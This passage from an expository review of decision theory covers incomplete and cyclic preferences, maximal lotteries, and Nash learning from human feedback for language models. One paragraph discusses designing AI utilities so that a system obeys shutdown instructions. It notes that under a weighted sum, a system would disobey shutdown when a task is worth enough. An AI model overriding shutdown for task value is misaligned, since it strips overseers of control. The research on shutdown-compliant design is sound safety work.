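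U is unique only up to the cone it describes. We can rescale its functions, add constants to them, or add an average of u₁ and u₂ to the set without changing the agent's preferences. Leonetti proved that the theorem also holds for countably many prizes, but that it requires a stronger continuity condition for uncountably many.

Some functions in U may not respect all of the agent's strict preferences. For example, u₁ ranks Bangkok for certain above a 25 per cent chance of Cardiff and u₂ ranks them equally, so the agent prefers Bangkok, but someone who maximised only u₂ could pick the lottery. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) gives conditions under which a suitably well-behaved set contains only functions that respect every strict preference. We can then find the undominated lotteries by maximising one function at a time, if the menu includes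 every mixture of its lotteries. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) shows that the original theorem's conditions guarantee that there is a set whose functions all respect strict preference.

### Uncertainty about probabilities

An agent may also have gaps in its preferences because it lacks precise beliefs. Truman Bewley's 1986 model uses one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The agent prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

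In the earlier umbrella example, taking the umbrella has a utility of 5, and leaving it has 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. If the walker's probabilities of rain range from 0.4 to 0.6, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility between 4 and 6, so she has no preference. A lighter umbrella with a utility of 5.5 wouldn't change that. A good weather forecast might give her a preference, but no forecast would help the agent who can't decide how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok.

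Beliefs and tastes can both be imprecise, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes. One way to represent this is to choose a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions separately, then pair every distribution with every function. Nau (2006) writes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that this is often done in practice but lacks a convincing basis in axioms. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead used a set of pairs, each with its own probability distribution and utility function.

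Sets of pairs are harder to handle mathematically because the average of two pairs may not be a pair. Suppose the best prize has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and a third prize lies in between. One pair assigns probability 0.2 to rain and utility 0.2 to the middle prize, and the other assigns 0.8 to both. If we receive the middle prize only when it rains, it contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to expected utility under the first pair and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the second, for an average of 0.34. If we receive it only when it is dry, it contributes 0.16 under both. The average probability of rain is 0.5, so the middle prize would need a utility of 0.68 in the rain and 0.32 in dry weather to make these average contributions, but a pair must assign it the same utility in both.

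Nau proved that if we drop completeness from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, preferences correspond to a convex set of expected-utility functions whose utilities may depend on the state of the world. At least one function in the set must consist of a probability distribution and a utility function that is the same in every state. To represent preferences using only functions of this kind, he needed a stronger axiom about how preferences between prizes carry over from one state to another. Even then, he cautioned, we can't tell from an agent's choices whether the probabilities are its real beliefs, because caring more about prizes when it rains has the same effect on choices as thinking rain more likely.

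### Lexicographic utilities

Some agents treat one objective as infinitely more important than another. A lexicographic utility represents such preferences by giving each option a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal, as in dictionary order. Its preferences are complete, unlike those of an agent that requires all of its utility functions to agree before it prefers one option to another.

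*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes lexicographic utilities for AI systems that must shut down when told to. Each option gets two numbers. The first represents whether the system follows the current instruction about shutdown, and the second represents how well it does its task. The system compares the second numbers only when the first are equal, so no task is valuable enough to make it disobey. If we used a weighted sum in which following the instruction was worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 points would be enough.

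These preferences violate continuity. Suppose the agent prefers obeying and completing the task to obeying and failing it, and prefers both to disobeying and completing it. Any lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes is worse than the middle one if it carries any chance of disobedience, so no probability makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and the middle outcome. The designer wants this, but it causes a problem under uncertainty. If almost every action slightly changes the probability of obedience, the agent will almost always choose based on those changes, and the task will hardly affect its choices.

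Gorno and Monteiro's proof for rankings of this kind shows why no utility function represents Helen, the car buyer who uses acceleration only to break ties in fuel efficiency. If one did, the slowest and fastest cars at each level of efficiency would have different utilities, with an interval between them. The intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because a more efficient car always ranks higher. Each interval would contain a rational number, so there would be at least as many rational numbers as levels of efficiency. This is impossible, because the levels are uncountable and the rational numbers are countable. Helen's ranking does have a multi-utility representation, since every complete and transitive ranking does, but it needs infinitely many functions.

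An agent can have lexicographic priorities and also leave some pairs of options unranked. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, recommend describing such an agent directly by the convex cone of changes it would welcome. This cone can represent preferences that violate continuity, which ordinary sets of expected utilities may fail to represent.

### Opaque sweetening

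Under expected multi-utility, an agent should compare options by the probabilities they give to each outcome. Caspar Hare's 2010 article *Take the Sugar* describes a case where this conflicts with comparing the outcomes in each state of the world. An agent finds prizes A and B incomparable, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. If a fair coin lands heads, A goes in the left box and B in the right, with the reverse for tails. The left box also gets a dollar. The agent must choose a box without seeing the coin or the prizes.

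Suppose A has utility 10 under one function and 0 under another, B has utility 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and the dollar adds 1 under both.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility under each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A and a dollar: (11, 1) | B and a dollar: (1, 11) | (6, 6) |
| Right box | B: (0, 10) | A: (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

Considered as a lottery, the left box is clearly better, because it gives the agent an even chance of A or B with a dollar added to each. This preference follows from independence and transitivity, whichever utility functions the agent has. But if the coin landed heads, the agent would have no preference between B and A plus a dollar, and if it landed tails, it would have no preference between A and B plus a dollar. The agent therefore knows that it would no longer prefer the left box once it found out how the coin landed.

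Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, conclude that the agent may take either box. They defend Competitiveness, a weak form of dominance. Roughly, an option is permissible if there is no state in which the agent would prefer the outcome of an alternative. The right box passes this test. The rival view, prospectism, permits an option only if it maximises expected utility under at least one acceptable way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. The left box has the higher expected utility under all of them, so prospectism requires the agent to take it. They argue that we should therefore reject prospectism.

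The dispute is over whether an agent must use the same utility function in every state. If it may use the second function for heads and the first for tails, the right box has a utility of 10 either way and the left box has a utility of 1. Nau's state-dependent utilities allow the same freedom. A defender of Competitiveness has to explain why an agent that finds both functions acceptable may switch between them according to a coin toss that is unrelated to the value of the prizes.

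Repeating the choice also favours the left box. If the agent chose ten thousand times, with a new toss each time, and the utilities added up across choices, always choosing left would almost certainly give it a higher total under both functions. But this doesn't show which box to take when the agent chooses only once, because it then gets one prize and may have good reason to wish it had the other.

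### Whether optimisers can recognise incomparable options

Wang claims that current AI agents can't tell incomparable options from equal ones because their designers build them as optimisers. He calls this the Identification Problem. Designers combine several objectives in two main ways, and Wang argues that neither lets an agent identify incomparability. With scalarisation, the agent adds the objectives together, usually with fixed weights, and maximises the total. With Pareto optimisation, it finds the options that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

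Scalarisation combines several objectives into a single weighted total, so the agent ranks every option as better than, worse than or equal to any other. If two options are tied, any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. The designer may have had no firm view about the weights, but the agent's ranking doesn't reflect that.

The claim about Pareto optimisation is only partly right, because a list of Pareto-optimal options doesn't show how a person ranks them. Wang points out that a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto optimal, whether a consumer finds them equally good or incomparable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can also both be Pareto optimal, since each does better than the other on one objective, though anyone would prefer the first.

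But an algorithm that compares the scores behind the list can distinguish equality from incomparability. Two options are equal if they have the same score on every objective, and incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some objective. The ranking also passes the small-improvement test. If we add an apple to the first bundle, it still has fewer oranges than the second, so neither dominates the other. The ranking has a multi-utility representation with one utility function for each objective. It leaves too many pairs unranked, though, because it treats every possible trade-off between the objectives as acceptable.

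Wang's own proposal solves this by narrowing the range of trade-offs. He imagines an agent with several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and that prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. The fruit buyer at the start of this section works this way, with an apple worth one orange in one model and two in another. The models rank the two bundles differently, even after a small improvement to one of them, but they would all rank the Holocaust and the cake the same way. Mathematically, this is again Pareto comparison, applied to the models' scores instead of the original objectives. So an agent made of optimisers can identify incomparable options if its designer chooses the right set of functions and keeps their scores separate.

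Under Wang's proposal, an agent with two objectives and two different sets of weights can never be indifferent between different bundles, because both models give two bundles equal scores only if the bundles are identical. The models might also disagree because they have learned too little about a single correct set of weights. Wang distinguishes his proposal from methods that assume such a set exists, but the calculation may be the same in both cases. We would need to find out why the models disagree, for example by checking whether more data reduces the disagreement. Wang doesn't test the idea on a real system.

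Measuring how randomly an agent chooses doesn't solve the problem either. Wang notes that an agent may be equally likely to choose either of two options because it values them equally, because it is uncertain, or because it can't compare them. Developers train reward models on human choices, which are ambiguous in the same way. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who must choose between incomparable answers may later reverse their choices, and so appear irrational in the data the system learns from. Wang considers letting people label options as incomparable, but doubts that most could reliably distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. Developers could instead run the small-improvement test on people's choices, which would give some evidence of a gap in their preferences, but not of whether it comes from values or ignorance.

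## Intransitive preferences and representations that allow cycles

A set of utility functions can represent an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked, but only if its preferences are transitive. If its preferences are intransitive only because it misses small differences, a single utility function with a threshold can represent them. If its strict preferences form a cycle, we need a function that takes a pair of options as input.

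### Differences too small to notice

The tea drinker from the last section likes sweeter tea but only notices differences of more than a gram of sugar. Her indifference isn't transitive, but her strict preference is, so her strict preferences can't form a cycle. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then A has over two grams more sugar than C, so she also prefers A to C.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for preferences of this kind. He showed that they are essentially equivalent to a utility function combined with a just noticeable difference, which is the smallest difference the agent can detect. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* attributes such thresholds in people to the limited accuracy of perception. In the simplest version the threshold is a constant δ, and A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ. These preferences meet two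 conditions:

- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for every option D, A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

To check the first condition, suppose u(A) is at least u(C). Then A exceeds D by more than δ, because C does. If u(C) is larger, C exceeds B by more than δ, because A does. The second condition holds because A exceeds C by more than 2δ, so no D can be within δ of both. The aid program, which separately counts readers and people who reach sixty, breaks the first condition, so a utility function with a threshold can't represent its preferences.

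### Where cycles come from

A threshold can produce a cycle when the agent compares options on several attributes, but not when it compares them on only one. The woman with the Christmas ornaments prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose the balls in each box have these true scores, and she can't see a difference of one point.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
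| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When she compares boxes 1 and 2, she sees that the red ball in box 1 is better and misses the two smaller differences in favour of box 2. The same thing happens with the other two pairs, so her preferences form a cycle.

Majority voting among the colours also produces a cycle, in the opposite direction. Box 2 beats box 1 on green and blue, box 3 beats box 2 on red and blue, and box 1 beats box 3 on red and green. An agent that compares options by majority vote among its objectives can therefore have cyclic preferences even though each objective ranks the options transitively. Wang's proposed agent avoids this by preferring an option only when all its reward models agree, but this leaves all three boxes unranked.

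Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Three options have six possible strict rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds by simulation that about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a majority cycle. It also proves, for its model of how people rank responses, that the probability that some options form a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

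Amos Tversky's additive difference model covers both of these rules. The agent takes the difference between two options on each attribute, applies a function φᵢ to it, and adds up the results:

x ≽ y exactly when Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) ≥ 0

Each φᵢ is increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so an advantage for x counts as an equal disadvantage for y. If φ is linear, the agent just adds up the scores, and the three boxes tie at 3 points each. If φ keeps only the sign of the difference, we get majority voting. If it is zero up to a threshold, we get the woman's rule. (These last two are limiting cases, because Tversky required φ to be continuous.)

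Preferences can cycle even when the agent ignores nothing. Suppose φ squares each difference and keeps its sign. Box 1 then beats box 2 by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, box 2 beats box 3 by 2, and box 3 beats box 1 by 2. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, proved that with three or more attributes the model is transitive only if every φᵢ is linear. With two attributes, it is transitive only if the two functions are the same except for a change of unit.

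Regret can produce cycles in the same way, with states of the world in place of attributes. In economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 theory, an agent compares what it would get in each state with what the other option would have given it. Suppose the three columns of the table are equally likely states and the rows are bets. If the agent takes bet 2 over bet 1, it misses out on 2 in the first state. If it takes bet 1, it misses out on 1 in each of the other two states. An agent whose regret grows with the square of the loss prefers bet 1, because 2² is more than 1² + 1². By the same reasoning, it prefers bet 2 to bet 3 and bet 3 to bet 1. An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent, since every bet gives an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2.

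### Tversky's experiment

Tversky tested whether people really choose in cycles. He started from a hypothetical employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates if their intelligence scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. Suppose candidates x, y and z score 120, 123 and 126 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers x to y and y to z for their experience, but z to x for intelligence. This rule resembles that of Helen, the car buyer who used acceleration to break ties in fuel efficiency, except that the employer also treats near-ties as ties.

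He then designed five gambles that might lead people to use a rule like this.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better odds when comparing gamble a with gamble e.

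Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who tended to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. He counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and he reported a statistically significant result for five. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

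In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened the participants, keeping 15 of 36. About 31 per cent of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the students realised that their preferences were intransitive. After hearing the threshold rule, one called it a reasonable way to choose.

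### Cycles or changing preferences?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that data like Tversky's don't show that anyone had a cyclic preference at any moment. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week at the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop. Each time, she is offered two of these places and chooses the one closer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she ranks them in that order, on Wednesdays the library comes first and the alumni centre last, and on Fridays the coffee shop comes first and the library last. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

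They therefore tested whether each participant could have drawn a transitive ranking at random for each choice. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, such a participant must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options. The reason is that x ranks above y and y above z with probability at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, and x ranks above z whenever both are true. With five or fewer options, any choice probabilities that satisfy these inequalities can come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

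Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45 per cent of the time, so for a, d and e the left side is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could easily explain this participant's violations (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants violated the inequalities significantly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations was significant even by his own standard.

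Five transitive rankings come close to reproducing the first participant's choices. Suppose this person is equally likely to have the ranking abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc or eabcd at each choice. We would then expect them to choose the larger prize between neighbours 80 per cent of the time, and e over a equally often. All ten predictions are within ten percentage points of what Tversky observed. But it is hard to see why anyone would have a ranking like cdeab, which starts in the middle of the list and ends with the two largest prizes. The threshold rule is a more natural explanation, and another participant described using it. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

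Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern also failed. The evidence that people have stable cyclic preferences is therefore weak. But an agent programmed with one of these rules will have cyclic preferences, so we still need a way to represent them.

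### A function of two lotteries

In 1974, the economist Wayne Shafer showed that a function r(x, y) of two options can represent intransitive preferences. It is positive if the agent prefers x, negative if the agent prefers y, and zero if the agent is indifferent. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) explains that this generalises ordinary utility, which is the case where r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). For a finite set of options, the values 1, 0 and −1 are enough to represent any complete preferences. The function only becomes informative when we require it to extend to lotteries in a regular way.

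Peter Fishburn introduced such an extension in 1982, called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. If lottery p gives prize a with probability p(a), and q gives prize b with probability q(b), then

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b)

where the sum covers every pair of prizes. In other words, we draw one prize from each lottery independently and take the average score. The agent prefers p if φ(p, q) is positive, prefers q if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. Skew-symmetric means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and bilinear means that φ is an average over the prizes in each lottery.

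Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 3. We can measure the relative sizes of these numbers, as well as the direction of each preference, by offering the agent a choice between c and a lottery that gives b with probability λ and a otherwise. The lottery's score against c is 2λ − 3(1 − λ), which is zero when λ = 3/5. Finding that the agent is indifferent at this λ therefore gives us the ratio of 2 to 3. The numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

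Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that preferences have an SSB representation if and only if they satisfy three axioms. Continuity requires that a strict preference survive small changes in the lotteries. Convexity requires, among other things, that an agent that prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefer any mixture of the two to the third. Symmetry is more technical, and Fishburn justified it by the idea that the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly as strongly as it disprefers q to p.

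These axioms drop two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements, transitivity and independence. In the example, the agent prefers a to b, so independence would require it to prefer an equal mixture of a and c to an equal mixture of b and c. But φ(½a + ½c, ½b + ½c) = ¼(1 − 3 − 2) = −1, so it prefers the mixture with b. The mixture with a loses by 3 when it gives a and the other gives c, and by 2 when it gives c and the other gives b. These losses outweigh the 1 by which a beats b.

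If we require transitivity again, each lottery's value is its expected utility divided by a weight that depends on its prizes. If we also require independence, then φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), which is ordinary expected utility. SSB utility always keeps completeness, because φ must be positive, negative or zero for every pair. It therefore can't distinguish incomparability from indifference. SSB utility coincides with Loomes and Sugden's regret theory when the outcomes of the two options are independent. If a separate die decided each of the three bets from the table, the regretful agent would be indifferent between them, because all three would be the same lottery.

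### A lottery that nothing beats

On the menu {a, b, c}, every option loses to another. But if the agent can also choose any lottery over these options, at least one lottery is never beaten.

To prove this, imagine a game in which player 1 picks a lottery p, player 2 picks a lottery q, and player 2 pays player 1 φ(p, q). Let v be the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, v is also the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Since φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), the two players are in the same position, so the highest payoff that player 2 can guarantee is also v, and the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 is therefore −v. So v = −v, and v must be 0. Player 1 therefore has a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, and the agent prefers no other lottery to it.

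This is called a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that some computer scientists call it a von Neumann winner.

To find it in the example, let x, y and z be the probabilities of a, b and c, and require that the lottery tie with each option:

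- Against a: −y + 3z = 0
- Against b: x − 2z = 0
- Against c: −3x + 2y = 0

So y = 3z and x = 2z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a gets 1/3, b gets 1/2 and c gets 1/6. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If c beat a by more, the probability of b, which beats c, would rise.

Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The same rule gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. The fourth proposal, D, gets probability 0 because it loses to A and C by 80, though it beats B by 10.

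An agent that chooses a maximal lottery may want to switch once the lottery produces an outcome. If the outcome is a, the agent would rather have c. Brandl and Brandt argue that an agent that can choose from every mixture has no reason to give up its maximal lottery, and so no reason to enter a money pump, but they assume that the agent treats the lottery as its final choice.

### Training language models on pairwise preferences

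Developers often tune a language model by asking people which of two responses they prefer, training a reward model to give each response a score, and then training the language model to earn high scores. Developers usually base the reward model on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Such a reward model can't represent a population whose majority preferences form a cycle.

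In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They then look for a policy (here, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt) whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. If two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response, both choosing this policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. If φ(y, y′) is the probability that a person prefers y minus the probability that they prefer y′, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery over responses.

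In one of their examples, three groups of people judge three responses. Each group has one strict preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group, 32 per cent of the people, prefers response 2 to response 1. The second, 34 per cent, prefers 1 to 3, and the third, also 34 per cent, prefers 3 to 2. The equilibrium policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.34 each and response 3 with probability 0.32. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores response 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximised this reward would always give response 1. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, that policy would always give response 2.

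*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows, however, that a maximal lottery can be sensitive to small changes in the population even when every majority preference keeps its direction. The rule for cycles of three explains why. If all three margins are 1 percentage point, each response gets probability 1/3, but if one margin rises to 3 points, one response gets 60 per cent and the others get 20 per cent each.

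Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward, because the best response depends on what the opponent does. In the example with a, b and c, a policy that mostly gives a should switch to c, then to b, then back to a. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which guarantees a unique equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the original one and raises the probability of responses that people would prefer to the mixture's. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the policy itself converges to the penalised equilibrium. With many older methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing all those policies would take too much memory for a language model.

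Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. It chose summaries from the best version of Nash-MD over those from a standard reward-trained model about 60 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this wasn't a fair comparison, because they hadn't tuned the settings carefully and the two methods used different learned models of human preference.

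A later paper, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), points out that the penalty biases the solution, and proves that another algorithm converges quickly to the original equilibrium. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding for a language model, which can produce many responses that almost nobody would prefer. An equilibrium would usually give such responses probability 0, as it does proposal D.

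Weakening the penalty also makes learning harder. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that standard methods' losses during training can grow exponentially as the penalty shrinks, because the model doesn't try enough different responses. Their method deliberately explores more and avoids this growth.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that Direct Nash Optimization, a related method from 2024, brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33 per cent win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the training data and supplied example answers, so the result may come more from learning from a stronger model than from handling cycles. Researchers have also applied the approach to image generators, as in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

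### What such an agent maximises

Training towards the equilibrium maximises the lowest probability with which people would prefer the policy's responses to those of any rival. This guarantee is a single number for each policy, but it doesn't represent the preferences it is calculated from. In the example with a, b and c, their worst scores are −3, −1 and −2. Ranking them by these guarantees puts b first and a last, although a beats b.

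The guarantee isn't an expected utility either. Averaging the three options' guarantees using the probabilities in the maximal lottery gives about −1.8, but the lottery's own guarantee is 0. We also can't turn the problem into ordinary reward maximisation by rewarding the model for beating the equilibrium policy. Against that policy, a, b and c all score 0, so every mixture of them earns the same reward. As we saw earlier, no utility function over outcomes can make a random policy uniquely optimal.

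The equilibrium policy doesn't reproduce the range of people's preferences. If A and B are the only responses and 60 per cent of people prefer A, it always gives A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that replacing the preference probabilities with a smooth function of them can't make the policy match people's preferences exactly. The policy also ignores how strongly people feel, so a response that 51 per cent slightly prefer beats one that the other 49 per cent strongly prefer.

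The cycles are in the preferences of the people who compared the responses, or in the predictions of the model that predicts their comparisons. The tuned language model only has to produce responses with the right probabilities, and it can do that without having cyclic preferences of its own.

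## Consistency across choice sets

We can find out whether an agent has incomplete or cyclic preferences of its own by comparing its choices from different menus. Suppose for now that there are finitely many options and that we know which ones the agent finds acceptable on each menu.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

The economist Amartya Sen named three conditions that such choices may meet:

- Alpha: if an option is acceptable on a menu, it is acceptable on every smaller menu that contains it.
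- Beta: if two options are both acceptable on a menu, then on any larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is.
- Gamma: if an option is acceptable on each of two menus, it is acceptable on the menu that combines them.

Sen explained alpha and beta with sport. Alpha requires a world champion from Pakistan to also be a champion of Pakistan. If Pakistan has two joint champions and one of them is a world champion, beta requires the other to be one too.

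The aid program from earlier violates beta. It prefers project X⁺ to X, which teaches fewer people to read, and can't compare either with Y. It accepts both projects from {X, Y}, but only X⁺ and Y from {X, X⁺, Y}, so adding X⁺ rules out X but not Y.

The program still satisfies alpha and gamma, as does any agent that accepts exactly the undominated options. Alpha holds because if nothing on a menu is better than Y, nothing on a smaller menu drawn from it is better either. Gamma holds because if neither of two menus contains anything better than Y, their union doesn't either.

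### What the conditions reveal about preferences

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) sets out the main theorems. Sen proved in 1971 that an agent's choices satisfy alpha and gamma if and only if the agent accepts the undominated options of some acyclic preference, meaning one whose strict part has no cycles.

To prove that the conditions are enough, we can say that the agent prefers x to y if it accepts only x from {x, y}. If it accepts x from a larger menu, alpha implies that it accepts x from every pair on that menu that includes x, so it prefers nothing on the menu to x. Conversely, if it prefers nothing on the menu to x, it accepts x from each of those pairs, and repeated use of gamma implies that it accepts x from the whole menu. Its choices from pairs therefore determine all its other choices. These preferences cannot form a cycle. If they did,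 the agent would accept nothing from a menu of the options in the cycle, since each would have another preferred to it, but the agent accepts something from every menu.

An agent satisfies both alpha and beta exactly when it chooses the best options according to a complete and transitive ranking. Alpha and beta imply gamma, so the previous proof applies, and beta makes the ranking transitive. Suppose the agent accepts x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. If it accepts z from {x, y, z}, then by alpha it accepts z from {y, z}. It also accepts y from {y, z}, so by beta it accepts y from {x, y, z}. In the same way, if it accepts y from {x, y, z}, it also accepts x. It must accept at least one of the three, so in every case it accepts x, and by alpha it accepts x from {x, z}.

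Economists often use one condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, in place of alpha and beta. If an agent ever accepts x when y is available, the axiom requires that it never accept y while rejecting x. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, show that the axiom guarantees a transitive ranking if the data include every menu of up to three options. Pairs alone aren't enough, because an agent that chooses a over b, b over c and c over a satisfies the axiom if we only offer it pairs. We never see the same two options together on different menus. People who compare a language model's responses usually see two at a time, so their answers can violate the axiom only if someone judges the same pair twice.

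### Choosing in stages

An agent with a long menu may divide it into batches, make a shortlist from each, and choose from the combined shortlists. Its choices are path independent if this always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. In symbols, C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)), where C(A) is the set of options it accepts from menu A. Benavoli and colleagues treat path independence as a minimal requirement of rationality.

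An agent can satisfy alpha and gamma without being path independent. Suppose it prefers a to b and b to c but has no view about how a compares with c. It accepts only a from {a, b, c}. But if it first compares a with b and drops b, it then faces {a, c} and accepts both.

Alva and Doğan prove that choices are path independent if and only if there is a list of strict rankings such that the agent accepts exactly the options that come top in at least one of them. Their example has the rankings a, c, b and b, c, a. On a menu with all three options, a and b each come top once, so the agent accepts them and rejects c. But c comes top once against a alone and once against b alone, so the agent accepts c from both pairs. Rejecting c from the combined menu therefore violates gamma.

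We can see how demanding each condition is by counting the choice functions that satisfy it. With three options, an agent can choose any of the 3 non-empty subsets of each pair and any of the 7 non-empty subsets of the full menu, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible choice functions.

| Conditions | What the agent accepts | Choice functions that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | The best options of a complete, transitive ranking | 13 |
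| Gamma and path independence | The undominated options when strict preference is transitive | 19 |
| Path independence | Every option that comes top in at least one of several strict rankings | 22 |
| Alpha and gamma | The undominated options when strict preference is acyclic | 25 |

### Cycles

An agent whose choices from pairs form a cycle cannot satisfy alpha. Suppose it takes a over b, b over c and c over a. It must accept something from {a, b, c}. If it accepts a, alpha requires it to accept a from {a, c} too, but it takes only c from that pair. Accepting b or c leads to the same kind of contradiction.

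Such an agent can still satisfy beta and gamma by accepting all three. Brandt and Dong describe this as a preference that varies with the menu. A strict preference may lapse when options are added, but it must persist when other options are removed. They credit Christopher Tyson with proving in 2008 that choices satisfy gamma if and only if they come from acyclic preferences that vary in this way.

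Other rules drop only part of the cycle, such as split cycle, a voting rule that discards the narrowest defeat in each cycle. In the earlier example, a beats b by 1, b beats c by 2 and c beats a by 3, so the rule discards b's defeat and chooses b. Without c on the menu, there is no cycle and the rule chooses a, which violates alpha. An agent that can also choose lotteries can satisfy alpha by choosing a maximal lottery, because a lottery that nothing beats on a large menu remains unbeaten on any smaller menu that still includes it.

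Some agents' preferences may be both incomplete and cyclic. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds signs of both in experimental data on choice under uncertainty. It notes that theorists have shown such preferences to be coherent in principle, but that nobody has built and tested a standard model of them, with mixtures and independence.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

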